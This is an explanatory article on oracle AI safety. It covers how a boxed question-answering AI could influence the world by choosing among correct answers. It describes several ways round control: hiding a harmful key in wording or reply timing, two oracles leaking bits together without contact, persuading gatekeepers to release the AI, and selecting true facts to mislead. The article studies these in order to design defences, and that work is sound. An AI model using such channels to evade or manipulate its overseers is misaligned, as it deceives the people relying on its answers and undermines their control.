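# Choice among valid answers as a channel of influence, and counterfactual oracles

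## Oracles and what a correctness requirement leaves open

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system designed to affect the world only through its answers to questions. Researchers proposed oracles as a safer kind of advanced AI than agents, which take actions in the world to achieve goals. An obvious requirement for an oracle is that its answers be correct. But many questions have more than one correct answer, and these can affect readers differently. The correctness requirement does not determine which one the oracle gives.

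### The idea and its early history

The name "oracle" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*. People were already disputing the proposal in December 2005 on SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI. In a post there, *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) gave the main reason for taking it seriously, though he said he had no settled opinion. It seemed easier to specify the goal of answering a question, with limits on what the system may do to find the answer, than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would wish. One could ask for the most accurate ten-page answer the system can find in five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information. The system's owners could ask for cures for diseases, or for advice on building more ambitious AI, before doing anything irreversible.

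A later paper from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, makes the same case by pointing to human disagreement. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an autonomous AI that they considered safe. But they would all describe a safe oracle as a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. The oracle doesn't need to contain a description of their values, which would be very long.

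This argument depends heavily on the word "accurately" and assumes that accuracy is all people want from an answer. When two accurate answers would influence their readers differently, the libertarian and the communist may well disagree about which one the oracle should give, so the specification would again have to account for their values.

### Why confinement leaves the answers

Bostrom's post also quotes Michael Wilson, another member of the list, who objected that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action allows it to optimise reality with the user as its intermediary. Bostrom replied mainly to the worry about who would get to ask the questions, and did not refute the point about intermediaries.

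Physical security does little to stop an oracle from influencing people through its answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* imagines the machine in a Faraday cage, surrounded by explosives and buried in a concrete bunker, but notes that people still have to read its output. The paper cites games in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He succeeded in three games out of five, although the gatekeepers stood to win ten dollars by refusing. Five games at such stakes are weak evidence about superintelligent machines, but they show that text alone can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper. Restricting the output to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow this sort of persuasion, but the paper concedes that the system could still push human development in some direction through the content of its answers. *Thinking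 inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines methods of control at greater length and concludes that even this narrow kind of AI presents considerable challenges.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, reduced the problem to a small model in which the box is perfect, so the system can affect the world only through its answers. After a question, it may give any of the outputs o₁ to oₙ, or one further output, e, which eventually leads its users to release the system. Release brings the highest possible reward, so a system that maximises reward will choose e. The model does not show how likely such an output is to exist. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume one on purpose, because a design that is safe on that assumption will also be safe in milder cases. The model also does not require e to be false, and if e is a true and responsive answer, it will pass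 a test for correctness.

A research programme called Scientist AI has made the subject pressing again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it, and explicitly linked the proposal to earlier work on oracles. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system would first be used to estimate the harm that other AI systems' actions could cause and to block actions whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold. Fortune (2026) contrasts this approach with that of the leading companies, which have invested in agents. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, mentions critics who doubt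 that the approach would be as technically solid in practice as on paper and think it may arrive too late to matter.

In the programme's founding paper, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote that the system must have only one valid probability for each query, because several equally correct answers would give a hidden agent inside it the freedom to influence events. Heitzig (2026) goes further in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, arguing that the problem is the discretion that remains when several answers would be valid, not influence itself. People consult an oracle to be informed, and therefore influenced, by its answers.

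### Valid answers

In this section, an answer is valid if it passes the correctness test set for the question. Validity in this sense depends on the test as much as on the facts, and some questions have far more valid answers than others.

If an oracle is asked for 17 + 25 and the test accepts a single number, 42 is the only valid answer and the oracle has no choice to make. The same is true of the date of the next solar eclipse. Although that question is about the future, the oracle's answer can't affect when the eclipse happens.

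A request for a proof is different because it can have many valid answers. Even a task as small as "name a prime factor of 91" has two, 7 and 13, and one division confirms either. A theorem may have a great many proofs, which differ in length, in the ideas they use and in what else a reader could do with those ideas. A proof-checking program accepts any proof in which each step follows from the ones before, and it can finish checking before anyone acts on the answer. The oracle's choice among valid proofs affects what readers learn, though not whether the theorem is true.

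With some predictions, the choice of answer affects the fact itself. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. A high probability attracts money and effort, while a low one drives them away. The reaction function f(p) gives the probability of success once the oracle has announced p, so an announcement is accurate exactly when f(p) = p. In the example, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all meet this condition and are self-fulfilling, though 0.8 is unstable. An oracle held to accuracy may therefore tell the founder that her chance of success is 10% or that it is 90%, and be right in either case. For the eclipse, which the announcement cannot affect, f is constant and there is only one valid answer. If people do the opposite of what the oracle predicts and f is discontinuous, there may be no valid answer.

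People do sometimes adapt their behavior to a prediction. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people interacted repeatedly with an AI system that predicted whether they would take one box or two. The system followed a fixed policy, which the participants did not know, and never updated its predictions. When it always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly as people adapted to it, but when it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about level. An arbitrary prediction can thus become more accurate because people respond to it, though this happened with only one of the two predictions here. The task was artificial, and the result does not measure how strongly investors or voters would react.

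Badly posed questions can also have more than one valid answer. The probability of one event given another is the probability of both divided by the probability of the second. If the second event is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any number counts as correct. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the premises of a question checked for consistency with what the system has learned. This check doesn't narrow the valid answers to the founder's question, because nothing in that question is inconsistent.

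### Room to steer and a motive to steer

To steer events deliberately, an oracle needs both a choice among valid answers with different effects and a motive, meaning a reason to prefer one of those answers for its effects. That reason could come from the system's reward or from goals it picked up during training. An oracle with a strong goal of changing the world can do very little to pursue it if it may only give the single correct result of a sum. If an oracle has a thousand valid proofs available but no preference about their effects, it may simply return the first one its search finds. That choice will still affect readers, possibly badly, but the proof was not selected for those effects.

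Some proposed remedies limit an oracle's room to choose among valid answers, while others target its motive to use that choice to influence people. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle has less room because it must pick its answer from a short list that people have judged safe in advance. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, which is meant to remove the motive. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, leaving it no choice. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, target the motive by seeking a predictor with no stake in what its predictions bring about. They do not claim that this also removes the room to choose. Where several self-fulfilling predictions exist, separate code chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit.

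An oracle's room to choose among valid answers is generally easier to inspect than its motives for choosing one over another, since one can read a list of permitted answers. These motives can arise from objectives that look harmless. The 2025 Scientist AI paper describes an oracle that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. Such an oracle might do well by making the world more predictable, which it could do through its answers.

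### Episodes, rewards and proper scoring rules

Whether an oracle has a motive of this kind depends on what its reward is and over what period the reward counts. The reward is a number that measures how well the system did. One question, together with its answer and reward, is called an episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it crucial that their low-bandwidth oracle be "myopic", meaning that it optimizes only for the reward from its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each safe on their own but dangerous in combination.

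Predictions are usually rewarded using a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster who expects the outcome to follow a certain distribution maximises the expected score by reporting that distribution, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces a general characterisation of such rules to McCarthy in 1956, and describes how work in meteorology, economics and psychology developed them in the 1970s.

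The simplest example is the quadratic rule, where the score is −(outcome − report)². Let X be the outcome, r the report, m the average value that the forecaster expects X to have, and V the variance of X, which measures how widely the forecaster expects X to scatter around m. Split the error into two parts:

X − r = (X − m) + (m − r)

Squaring gives (X − m)² + 2(X − m)(m − r) + (m − r)². On average the first term equals V. The middle term averages to zero, because X − m does and m − r is a fixed number. So

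expected score = −V − (m − r)²

The forecaster cannot change V. The other term is never positive and is zero only when r = m, so the best report is m, the forecaster's true expectation.

Suppose an oracle believes that an event has probability 0.7, and X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of −0.21, which is better than the −0.25 for reporting 0.9 or the −0.30 for reporting 1. Other plausible rules can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the outcome and the report, reporting 0.7 would give an expected score of −0.42, while reporting 1 would give the best possible expected score, −0.30.

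Armstrong and O'Rourke give a whole family of proper rules, one for each strictly convex differentiable function g:

S(X, r) = g(r) + (X − r)g′(r)

The expected score is g(r) + (m − r)g′(r), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at r. A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below the curve everywhere except at the point of contact, so the expected score is highest when r = m. Setting g(r) = r² gives the quadratic rule plus X², and the added term does not change which report is best as long as the report cannot affect X.

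The result depends on that condition. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that proper scoring rules reward honest reports on the assumption that predictions cannot influence outcomes. The assumption fails for the founder's oracle because both m and V now depend on the report. The expected score under the quadratic rule becomes −V(r) − (m(r) − r)². The second term is zero at every self-fulfilling prediction, so it doesn't favor any of them. The first term generally differs between them, so the rule gives the oracle an incentive to choose a report that makes the outcome less uncertain.

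## How much influence fits into a choice among correct answers

If a question has N valid answers and an oracle may give any of them, the oracle's choice can carry at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is a choice between two options. The choice can carry at most one bit when the oracle is asked for a prime factor of 91, which could be 7 or 13, and none when it is asked for the sum 17 + 25, which has only one valid answer.

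### Counting the valid answers

The number of valid versions of an answer grows quickly with its length. Suppose an oracle writes a correct report with 40 places where either of two wordings will do, such as "begin" or "start". If the choices are independent, the report has 2⁴⁰ valid versions, about 1.1 trillion, and the choice among them can carry 40 bits. That is enough to encode any sequence of eight letters, and a test that checks only the facts will pass every version.

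The oracle can choose more than its wording. If the report makes ten points and any order is acceptable, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, or 21.8 bits. Choosing among three levels of detail for each point adds 15.8 bits, and choosing one point to emphasise adds 3.3. Independent choices multiply the number of versions, so their bits add up, and these three contribute about 41 bits on top of those from wording. If the test also allows omissions, the oracle can leave out some of the points, which can mislead readers even when every remaining sentence is true.

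A strict answer format reduces the room for influence but does not always eliminate it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists a restriction to yes/no answers among earlier safety proposals. Such an answer carries one bit, or 1.6 bits if the oracle may also decline to answer. The timing of the reply can also carry information. Security engineers call this a covert timing channel, which *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, describes as signalling through changes in response time. An oracle that can reply in any one of 60 seconds can convey another 5.9 bits if somebody logs the time.

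### Free wording in existing language models

Research on text watermarks shows how much of this room a sender can use in practice. A watermark is a signal hidden in a language model's choice of words, which a program with a secret key can read later. *ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) hid messages of one to four bytes (8 to 32 bits) in texts of 300 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text barely changed by the usual statistical measure, perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better. On the model Qwen3-8B, perplexity was 3.89 with a four-byte message and 3.94 without one. Program code with a hidden two-byte (16-bit) message also did about as well as code without one on tests of whether it worked correctly.

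Four bytes in 300 tokens is only about 0.1 bits per token. One reason for the low rate is that the reader sees the word the model wrote but not the alternatives. Gilani and colleagues calculated the limit for a simplified case in which the model always chooses with equal probability between two words drawn at random from a large vocabulary. If the reader does not know the pair, each word carries at most about 0.28 bits instead of one. At that rate, the 40 places in the report would carry about 11 bits. log₂ N is therefore an upper limit that a sender reaches only if the receiver knows the options.

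Factual questions leave less room for choice than open-ended ones. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that SynthID, its own text watermark, works less well on factual prompts because the wording can vary less. When a system does use the room it has, readers don't seem to notice. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the company's researchers analysed about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, some watermarked and some not, and found no difference in how users rated their quality or usefulness.

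*SimpleMark* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that text cannot carry a single bit of a message if the probability of each next word must stay exactly the same for every message and every secret key. The text then has the same distribution whichever message the sender chose, so reading it reveals nothing about that choice. The paper also proves that the capacity approaches zero as the permitted change in the probabilities does. ArcMark avoids this limit by keeping the probabilities unchanged only on average over the possible keys. Under any one key, some words become more likely than before.

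A large set of valid answers gives an oracle no influence through the choice among them if something outside its control fixes the probability of each answer. For example, if a trusted random device picks among a thousand valid answers, the selection carries no bits from the oracle.

These experiments measure how much information word choices can carry, but they don't test motive, because a program written by the researchers chose the words. They also depend on a receiver who has the key. A choice between "begin" and "start" will hardly influence a human reader who doesn't know it means anything.

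### Bits and stakes

Bits measure how much an oracle can communicate through its choice, but even a one-bit choice can have large consequences. Suppose a health ministry asks for a drug that cures a certain infection in at least 95% of patients, and two drugs do. One damages some patients' kidneys years later, and the other encourages resistant strains. If the correctness test checks only cure rates, both answers pass, and choosing between them takes one bit. If the ministry then buys the recommended drug for the whole country, the oracle's choice determines which harm the country suffers. By comparison, the 40 bits in the report's choice of synonyms may affect no one.

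Suppose the valid answers differ in their effect on something the oracle cares about, and these effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An oracle that picks the best of two answers (one bit of choice) gains 0.56σ on average compared with a random pick. With 32 answers it gains about 2.1σ, and with 1,024 (ten bits) about 3.2σ. Going from one bit to ten therefore multiplies the gain by less than six, while σ, which measures the stakes, can differ between two questions by a factor of millions.

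A limit on bits is still useful where harm requires a long message, such as a detailed argument or a working computer program.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth oracle relies on such a limit. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) explains the idea by treating the harmful message as a secret key. Alice asks the questions, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees everything Alice sees. If Eve learns the whole key, the oracle gets the highest possible reward. Eve can also stand for Alice after a persuasive argument has changed her mind. Let K be the length in bits of the key, which is the shortest message that does harm.

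Alice estimates K and makes a list L of far fewer than 2ᴷ allowed answers, from which the oracle must choose one. If L has 32 entries, the answer carries five bits, which is too few to contain the key if K is 40. Listing useful answers is also more efficient than allowing any short string, because most short strings are gibberish.

The list tells the oracle what it may say, and the reward tells it what Alice wants to know. If L is a list of companies and she wants to know whose shares will do best this year, she can wait until the end of the year and pay

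R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r is the rank of the one the oracle named. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The reward doesn't have to come from a formula. Alice could have the oracle pick from a thousand research projects, fund its choice along with another project drawn at random, and reward the oracle if she judges that its choice did better. Her judgement may be entirely subjective, which makes the design suitable for questions that are hard to specify.

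Because Alice reads the answer before the outcome is known, the answer can change the outcome. Armstrong therefore recommends questions that are "top answer preserving". Take the entry with the highest expected reward if the oracle says nothing. The question is top answer preserving if the same entry has the highest expected reward when each entry is judged on the assumption that the oracle announces it:

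the o in L that maximises E[R(o) | no answer] = the o in L that maximises E[R(o) | answer o]

A toy experiment in the same paper shows what happens when this condition fails. Armstrong trained a small neural network on 26 imaginary companies, A to Z, whose average profits fall in steps of 1 from 23 for A. The network was shown 14 of them at a time and had to name the most profitable. In one version, naming a company raised its profit by 10 if it was A, C, E and so on, and lowered it by 10 if it was B, D, F and so on. Suppose the 14 include B and C but not A. If the network gives no answer, B leads C on average by 22 to 21. If it names B, B's average drops to 12, and if it names C, C's rises to 31. The best answer is therefore C, which is correct once given, although B would probably have been the most profitable without it. The network was less accurate in this version than in one where its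 answers had no effect, because it had a more complicated rule to learn.

*Armstrong's Contest* (2019), which offered prizes for good questions to ask oracles, acknowledges that a low-bandwidth answer, one picked from a short list, is a self-confirming prediction. The list limits how many outcomes the oracle can promote this way, but the oracle still chooses which one.

The design also needs a myopic oracle, since one that gave weight to later rewards could pass on a 40-bit key in eight answers of five bits. Armstrong's paper also considers an oracle that gives later episodes only a little weight. Alice can deter it from leaking by asking questions that have one clearly best answer. If the best answer earns 1, the runner-up earns 0.9 and the oracle values the effect of a leak at 0.05, it will not give up 0.1 to leak. But if two answers are equally good, the oracle can leak through its choice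 between them without losing any reward, and even the slightest weight on later episodes is enough to determine which it gives. The two drugs are tied in this way if the reward depends only on cure rates.

### Two safe lists in combination

Many useful questions have more possible answers than a safe list can hold, so Alice may be tempted to divide them up. Armstrong and O'Rorke discuss a question with 1,024 possible answers, split between two oracles that may each give five bits. One oracle could pick one of 32 groups, and the other could pick one of the 32 answers in that group. Suppose the shortest harmful message is eight bits long. Neither oracle can send it alone, but their combined ten bits can contain it. If Alice needs both halves before she can test either, neither oracle has received its reward when Eve reads the combined message, so both benefit from it.

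The oracles can do this without any contact with each other. In Armstrong's 2017 version, Alice faces a hundred doors, with a prize behind one and traps behind the rest. The key is six bits long. She asks one oracle for the first digit of the right door's number and a second oracle for the second digit. Each oracle has ten options, so each can encode three bits of the key in its answer. If the second oracle suspects that Eve lacks only three bits, it has a reason to supply them. The first oracle can predict this, so it has a reason to send the first three.

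The remedy is to check and reward the first half of the answer before asking for the second. Suppose instead that there are ten doors with another ten behind each, and that a sign behind the correct first door confirms the choice. Alice asks the first oracle which door to take, walks through it, sees the sign and rewards the oracle. That episode ends before Eve can have the whole key, so the first oracle gains nothing by leaking part of it and has every reason to answer honestly. The second oracle then has no partial key to complete, and it cannot send the whole key alone.

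The same procedure works for the 1,024 answers if Alice can verify the group before asking about the entry, but often she can't. For example, she can't check half the digits of a password until she has the other half.

Even when the remedy works, Eve still sees all ten bits. The remedy removes the first oracle's reason to put part of a key in them, but only if that oracle is indifferent to what happens after its own episode.

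One contest entrant, sandfort, proposed deliberately getting a series of short answers. Each oracle in the series would earn a nonzero reward only if a rare random event hid its answer. Alice would then almost never have to work out a score and could ask the next question immediately, stopping the series after the first hidden answer. With high probability she would receive the whole series, as if from a high-bandwidth oracle. Sandfort concedes that this version is no safer than the original. After enough answers, the length limit no longer protects Alice, and she has to rely on the reward rule.

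### Estimating K

A limit on length is only as reliable as the estimate of K it is based on. Armstrong's paper treats K as unknown to Alice and says it could be very small if the oracle's box is badly built and easy to hack, or huge if the oracle has to convince a large group of sceptical outsiders who each hold a veto. *Contest* gives the example of choosing among a million AI safety projects, which takes about 20 bits. It is hard to imagine a persuasive argument of 20 bits, or roughly four letters. But a six-digit access code also has a million possibilities, so 20 bits are enough to reveal one.

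The length of a harmful message also depends on what its receiver already has. If a program outside the box holds a thousand prepared plans, ten bits can tell it which one to carry out. To estimate K, Alice would therefore need to know who or what might receive the message, as well as the oracle and the list.

Computer security offers a discouraging precedent for setting such limits. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* rated a leak of more than 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered leaks below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, partly because removing them could be very costly. Neither reason has much to do with the harm a leak could do, and even one bit per second is enough to leak a 64-bit encryption key in just over a minute.

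Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected to judging leaks by their long-run rate, or capacity. They described a channel that sends its first bit in one tick, the second in two ticks, the third in four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero and the capacity is zero. Yet the channel delivers any four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. They proposed adding a "small message criterion" stating what length of message the system's owners will tolerate, over what time and with what accuracy. Such a criterion is closer to what Alice needs than a limit on rate, but someone still has to decide which lengths are dangerous.

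If the list is short enough, Alice can partly do without an estimate by reading every entry in advance. That is easy with 32 entries, laborious with 1,024 and hopeless with a million. Reading would reveal an entry that is itself a dangerous set of instructions, but it would help much less with the two drugs, because their names are harmless and she may not know their later effects.

A commenter on *Contest* described a harder case. Suppose a dangerous AI is about to emerge, and Alice asks the oracle which of several actions to take, one of which would stop the AI. If the new AI would give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle will recommend a different action. All the actions may look sensible, and Alice may not know that the choice affects the new AI. If there are only two actions to choose from, the harmful message is one bit long.

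## Steering people by selecting among true statements

An adviser who never says anything false can still change someone's mind by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose an investor asks an oracle about a project. The relevant facts are 60% favourable if the project is good and 40% favourable if it is bad, and the investor starts out thinking the two equally likely. The oracle knows ten facts about the project and states three, all true and all favourable.

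If the investor takes these for random draws, each one multiplies her odds that the project is good by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Three multiply them by 1.5³ = 3.375, which raises her probability from 50% to 3.375/4.375, or 77%.

Now suppose she knows that the oracle states three favourable facts whenever it has three. She has learned only that at least three of the ten facts are favourable. The chance of that is 98.8% for a good project and 83.3% for a bad one, so the odds that the project is good rise by a factor of only 1.19, and her probability that it is good ends at about 54%.

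A typical bad project has four favourable facts out of ten, and an investor who saw all ten would estimate a 31% chance that the project is good. The oracle can raise a trusting reader's estimate to 77% by stating three of the favourable facts, or lower it to 23% by stating three of the unfavourable ones. There are 120 ways to choose three facts from ten, which is nearly seven bits by the log₂ N measure, but choosing between these two selections takes only one bit.

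The more the oracle knows, the less its three favourable facts are worth:

| Facts the oracle knows | Belief of a reader who assumes random draws | Belief of a reader who knows how the oracle picks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 77% |
| 5 | 77% | 68% |
| 10 | 77% | 54% |
| 20 | 77% | 50.1% |

Even a little suspicion makes the investor harder to steer. If the oracle knows ten facts and she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it picks favourable ones, her estimate moves to 68% instead of 77%. If she thinks the chance is even, her estimate moves to 57%, because three favourable facts in a row are evidence of picking.

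### When scepticism undoes the selection

The investor whose estimate is 54% assumes that the oracle could state only three facts. If she knows it could just as easily have stated all ten, she has reason to suspect the seven it left out. Treating them all as unfavourable would lower her estimate to 16%. An oracle whose goal is to get her to invest, and which has a fourth favourable fact, will therefore state it, raising her estimate to 31%. She would reach the same estimate if she had seen all ten facts, so the oracle gains nothing by selecting among them.

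Milgrom proved a general version of this in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In his "persuasion game", a salesman may be as vague as he likes about his product but may not lie. Milgrom notes that the economist Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument. Grossman's paper on disclosure also appeared in 1981.

The salesman can always report all his data exactly, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. But a rational buyer who understands his strategy is right on average. If her estimates are never too low and are right on average, they are never too high either. So in equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing that matters to her decision, a result economists call unravelling.

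The full-disclosure result requires demanding conditions. The buyer must be able to check the facts and take them all in. She must know that the salesman wants to sell more, so that she can tell which way he would slant his report. She must also be able to detect withholding. Milgrom writes that the model in effect lets her verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines cases where the buyer cannot tell whether the seller knows anything. Suppose half of all products are good, and the seller's test is inconclusive half the time. The seller stays silent if he learns that his product is bad or if the test was inconclusive. Of every four products, on average, one is known to be bad, one is known to be good and two are untested, one of them good. A buyer who meets silence therefore believes that the product has a one-in-three chance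 of being good. If she knew that the test had been conclusive, she would conclude from the silence that the product was bad.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one he reported. Like the investor at 54%, she isn't fooled, but she can no longer recover everything he knows.

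People who consult an advanced oracle will often fail to meet several of these conditions at once. They seldom know how many relevant facts it has, and they could not read them all. They may not know what goals it has, if any. An investor on guard against an oracle that favours investment might not notice that it had picked facts to favour one supplier.

### Choosing what to investigate

Even a reader who understands the selection perfectly can end up acting as the adviser wishes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but must by law report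 the full outcome.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he chooses an investigation that settles the matter, she convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge then believes that an incriminated defendant is guilty with probability 30/60, or exactly 50%, which is enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

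The judge gains nothing from it. She reaches the right verdict for 70 of 100 defendants (30 guilty and 40 innocent), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

The figure of 60% can be read from a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief. The payoff is 0 below 50% and 1 from there up. An investigation can leave the judge with one of several beliefs, whose average, weighted by probability, must equal the starting belief of 30%. The prosecutor's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs at those beliefs, with the same weights. Its highest possible value is the height at 0.3 of the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), which is 0.6. In general, the sender gains when the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff graph is above the graph at the starting belief.

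The rational judge's average belief stays the same whichever investigation the prosecutor chooses. The prosecutor exploits the jump in her behaviour when her belief in guilt reaches 50%. If her response were proportional to her belief, no investigation could change her average response.

The same thing can happen to the investor who knows how the oracle picks. Suppose she funds any project that she thinks is more likely good than bad. In 91% of cases the oracle has at least three favourable facts, and her belief that the project is good rises to 54%, so she invests. In the other 9% her belief falls to about 7% on average, so her beliefs still average 50%. If she had seen all ten facts, her belief would have exceeded 50% in only 40% of cases.

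Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot hide or distort results. An oracle's operators could impose a similar rule by requiring it to report every analysis it runs. But the prosecutor follows such a rule and still doubles his convictions, so an oracle that chooses which analyses to run would keep some influence.

### Repeated selection

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of selection fades as true facts accumulate over many rounds of conversation. Their simulations used the same 60% and 40% odds as the investor's case. In each round, a simulated user states an opinion, and the chatbot sees two new facts and reports one, sometimes picking at random and sometimes picking the one that best supports what the user just said. The user updates exactly as probability theory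 requires. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each setting and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of something false.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. When users assumed that the chatbot was impartial, flattery in only 10% of rounds produced significantly more failures than an impartial chatbot did. Users who knew that it might be selecting facts to flatter them, and tried to infer how often, did better, but they still had significantly more failures than with an impartial chatbot once it flattered them in 20% of rounds or more. For these users, a truthful flatterer was more dangerous than one that made facts up, probably because selection among real facts is harder to detect statistically.

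The simulated chatbot only agreed with whatever the user said last. An oracle with a fixed aim could have more influence. Suppose it aims to make a bad project look good, and each fact about the project has a 60% chance of being unfavourable. Each round, the oracle sees two new facts and states a favourable one if there is one. It can do so in 1 − 0.6² = 64% of rounds, which is more often than random facts about a good project would be favourable. A reader who takes these facts for random draws will typically be 99% sure that the project is good after roughly 40 rounds. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how agreeable AI can mislead a perfectly rational user who makes the same error of treating a biased sample as if it came from the world at large.

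### An experiment in which nobody could lie

Real people are neither as trusting nor as sceptical as these simple readers. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, provide the cleanest measurement, because their experiment made false statements impossible. They recruited 414 students and made each one a sender or a receiver for 30 rounds. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew N balls from it. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. The sender saw the urn's colour and all the draws, then showed the receiver up to K of them. Receivers earned more for accurately estimating the chance that the urn was red, while senders earned more when the estimate was high. Everyone knew N and K, and saw all the drawn balls after each round.

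Most senders showed their best balls. Receivers who saw a single A put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when the sender had drawn one ball, and at 64% when the sender had drawn 50. They discounted for selection, but with 50 draws their estimates were still about 10 percentage points higher than the senders' behaviour justified.

Receivers learned much less about the urn's colour when senders had 50 balls to choose from. When the sender could show three balls, the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate was 0.59 with three draws, 0.62 with ten and 0.15 with 50. The correlation with 50 draws might have been lower still if every sender had been willing to mislead. Farina and colleagues classed 17% of senders in that version as deception-averse, because they held back misleading balls when the urn was yellow, even though this reduced their earnings. An oracle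 may or may not hold back misleading statements in the same way.

### Search rankings and AI summaries

Research on selection by machines began with search engines. In 2015, the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Each group was shown links to the same web pages about the candidates, but ranked in a different order. Rankings that favoured one candidate raised the number of participants who preferred that candidate by 20% or more. Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues replicated the effect in 2017. The increase was 39% without a warning, 22% when an alert told participants that the ranking was biased, and 14% with a more detailed alert.

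A 2021 study led by Tim Draws reported a different result. Participants with mild opinions on debated topics saw balanced sets of search results in more or less biased orders, and the order did not affect how much their attitudes changed. Draws and colleagues suspected that people adopt the majority view among the pages they read. If so, ranking matters mainly when it keeps people from seeing some of the pages.

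AI summaries can influence readers through what they include and omit. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary that drew only on those twelve results and covered either the benefits or the harms. The summaries shifted attitudes in the direction of their slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, even though the omitted results were on the same page. The study isolates the effect of emphasis well, but not the effect of selecting among true statements, because some of the material was false.

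*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing selection among true statements. According to *AI biases can influence people's perception of history* (2026), 1,912 participants read summaries of the 1919 Seattle General Strike and 1968 student protests from either GPT-4o or Wikipedia. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell says that asking a chatbot for historical facts can influence opinions even when the facts are accurate and nobody has asked it to persuade. He calls the effects "modest" but thinks they could compound with frequent use. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were also 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries put a positive slant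 on it.

### Chatbots that argue for a conclusion

Few trials of persuasive chatbots separate the effect of selecting accurate facts from the effect of making false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments. Its main result measures persuasive skill in general, so it doesn't show how much of the AI's advantage would remain if false claims were prohibited.

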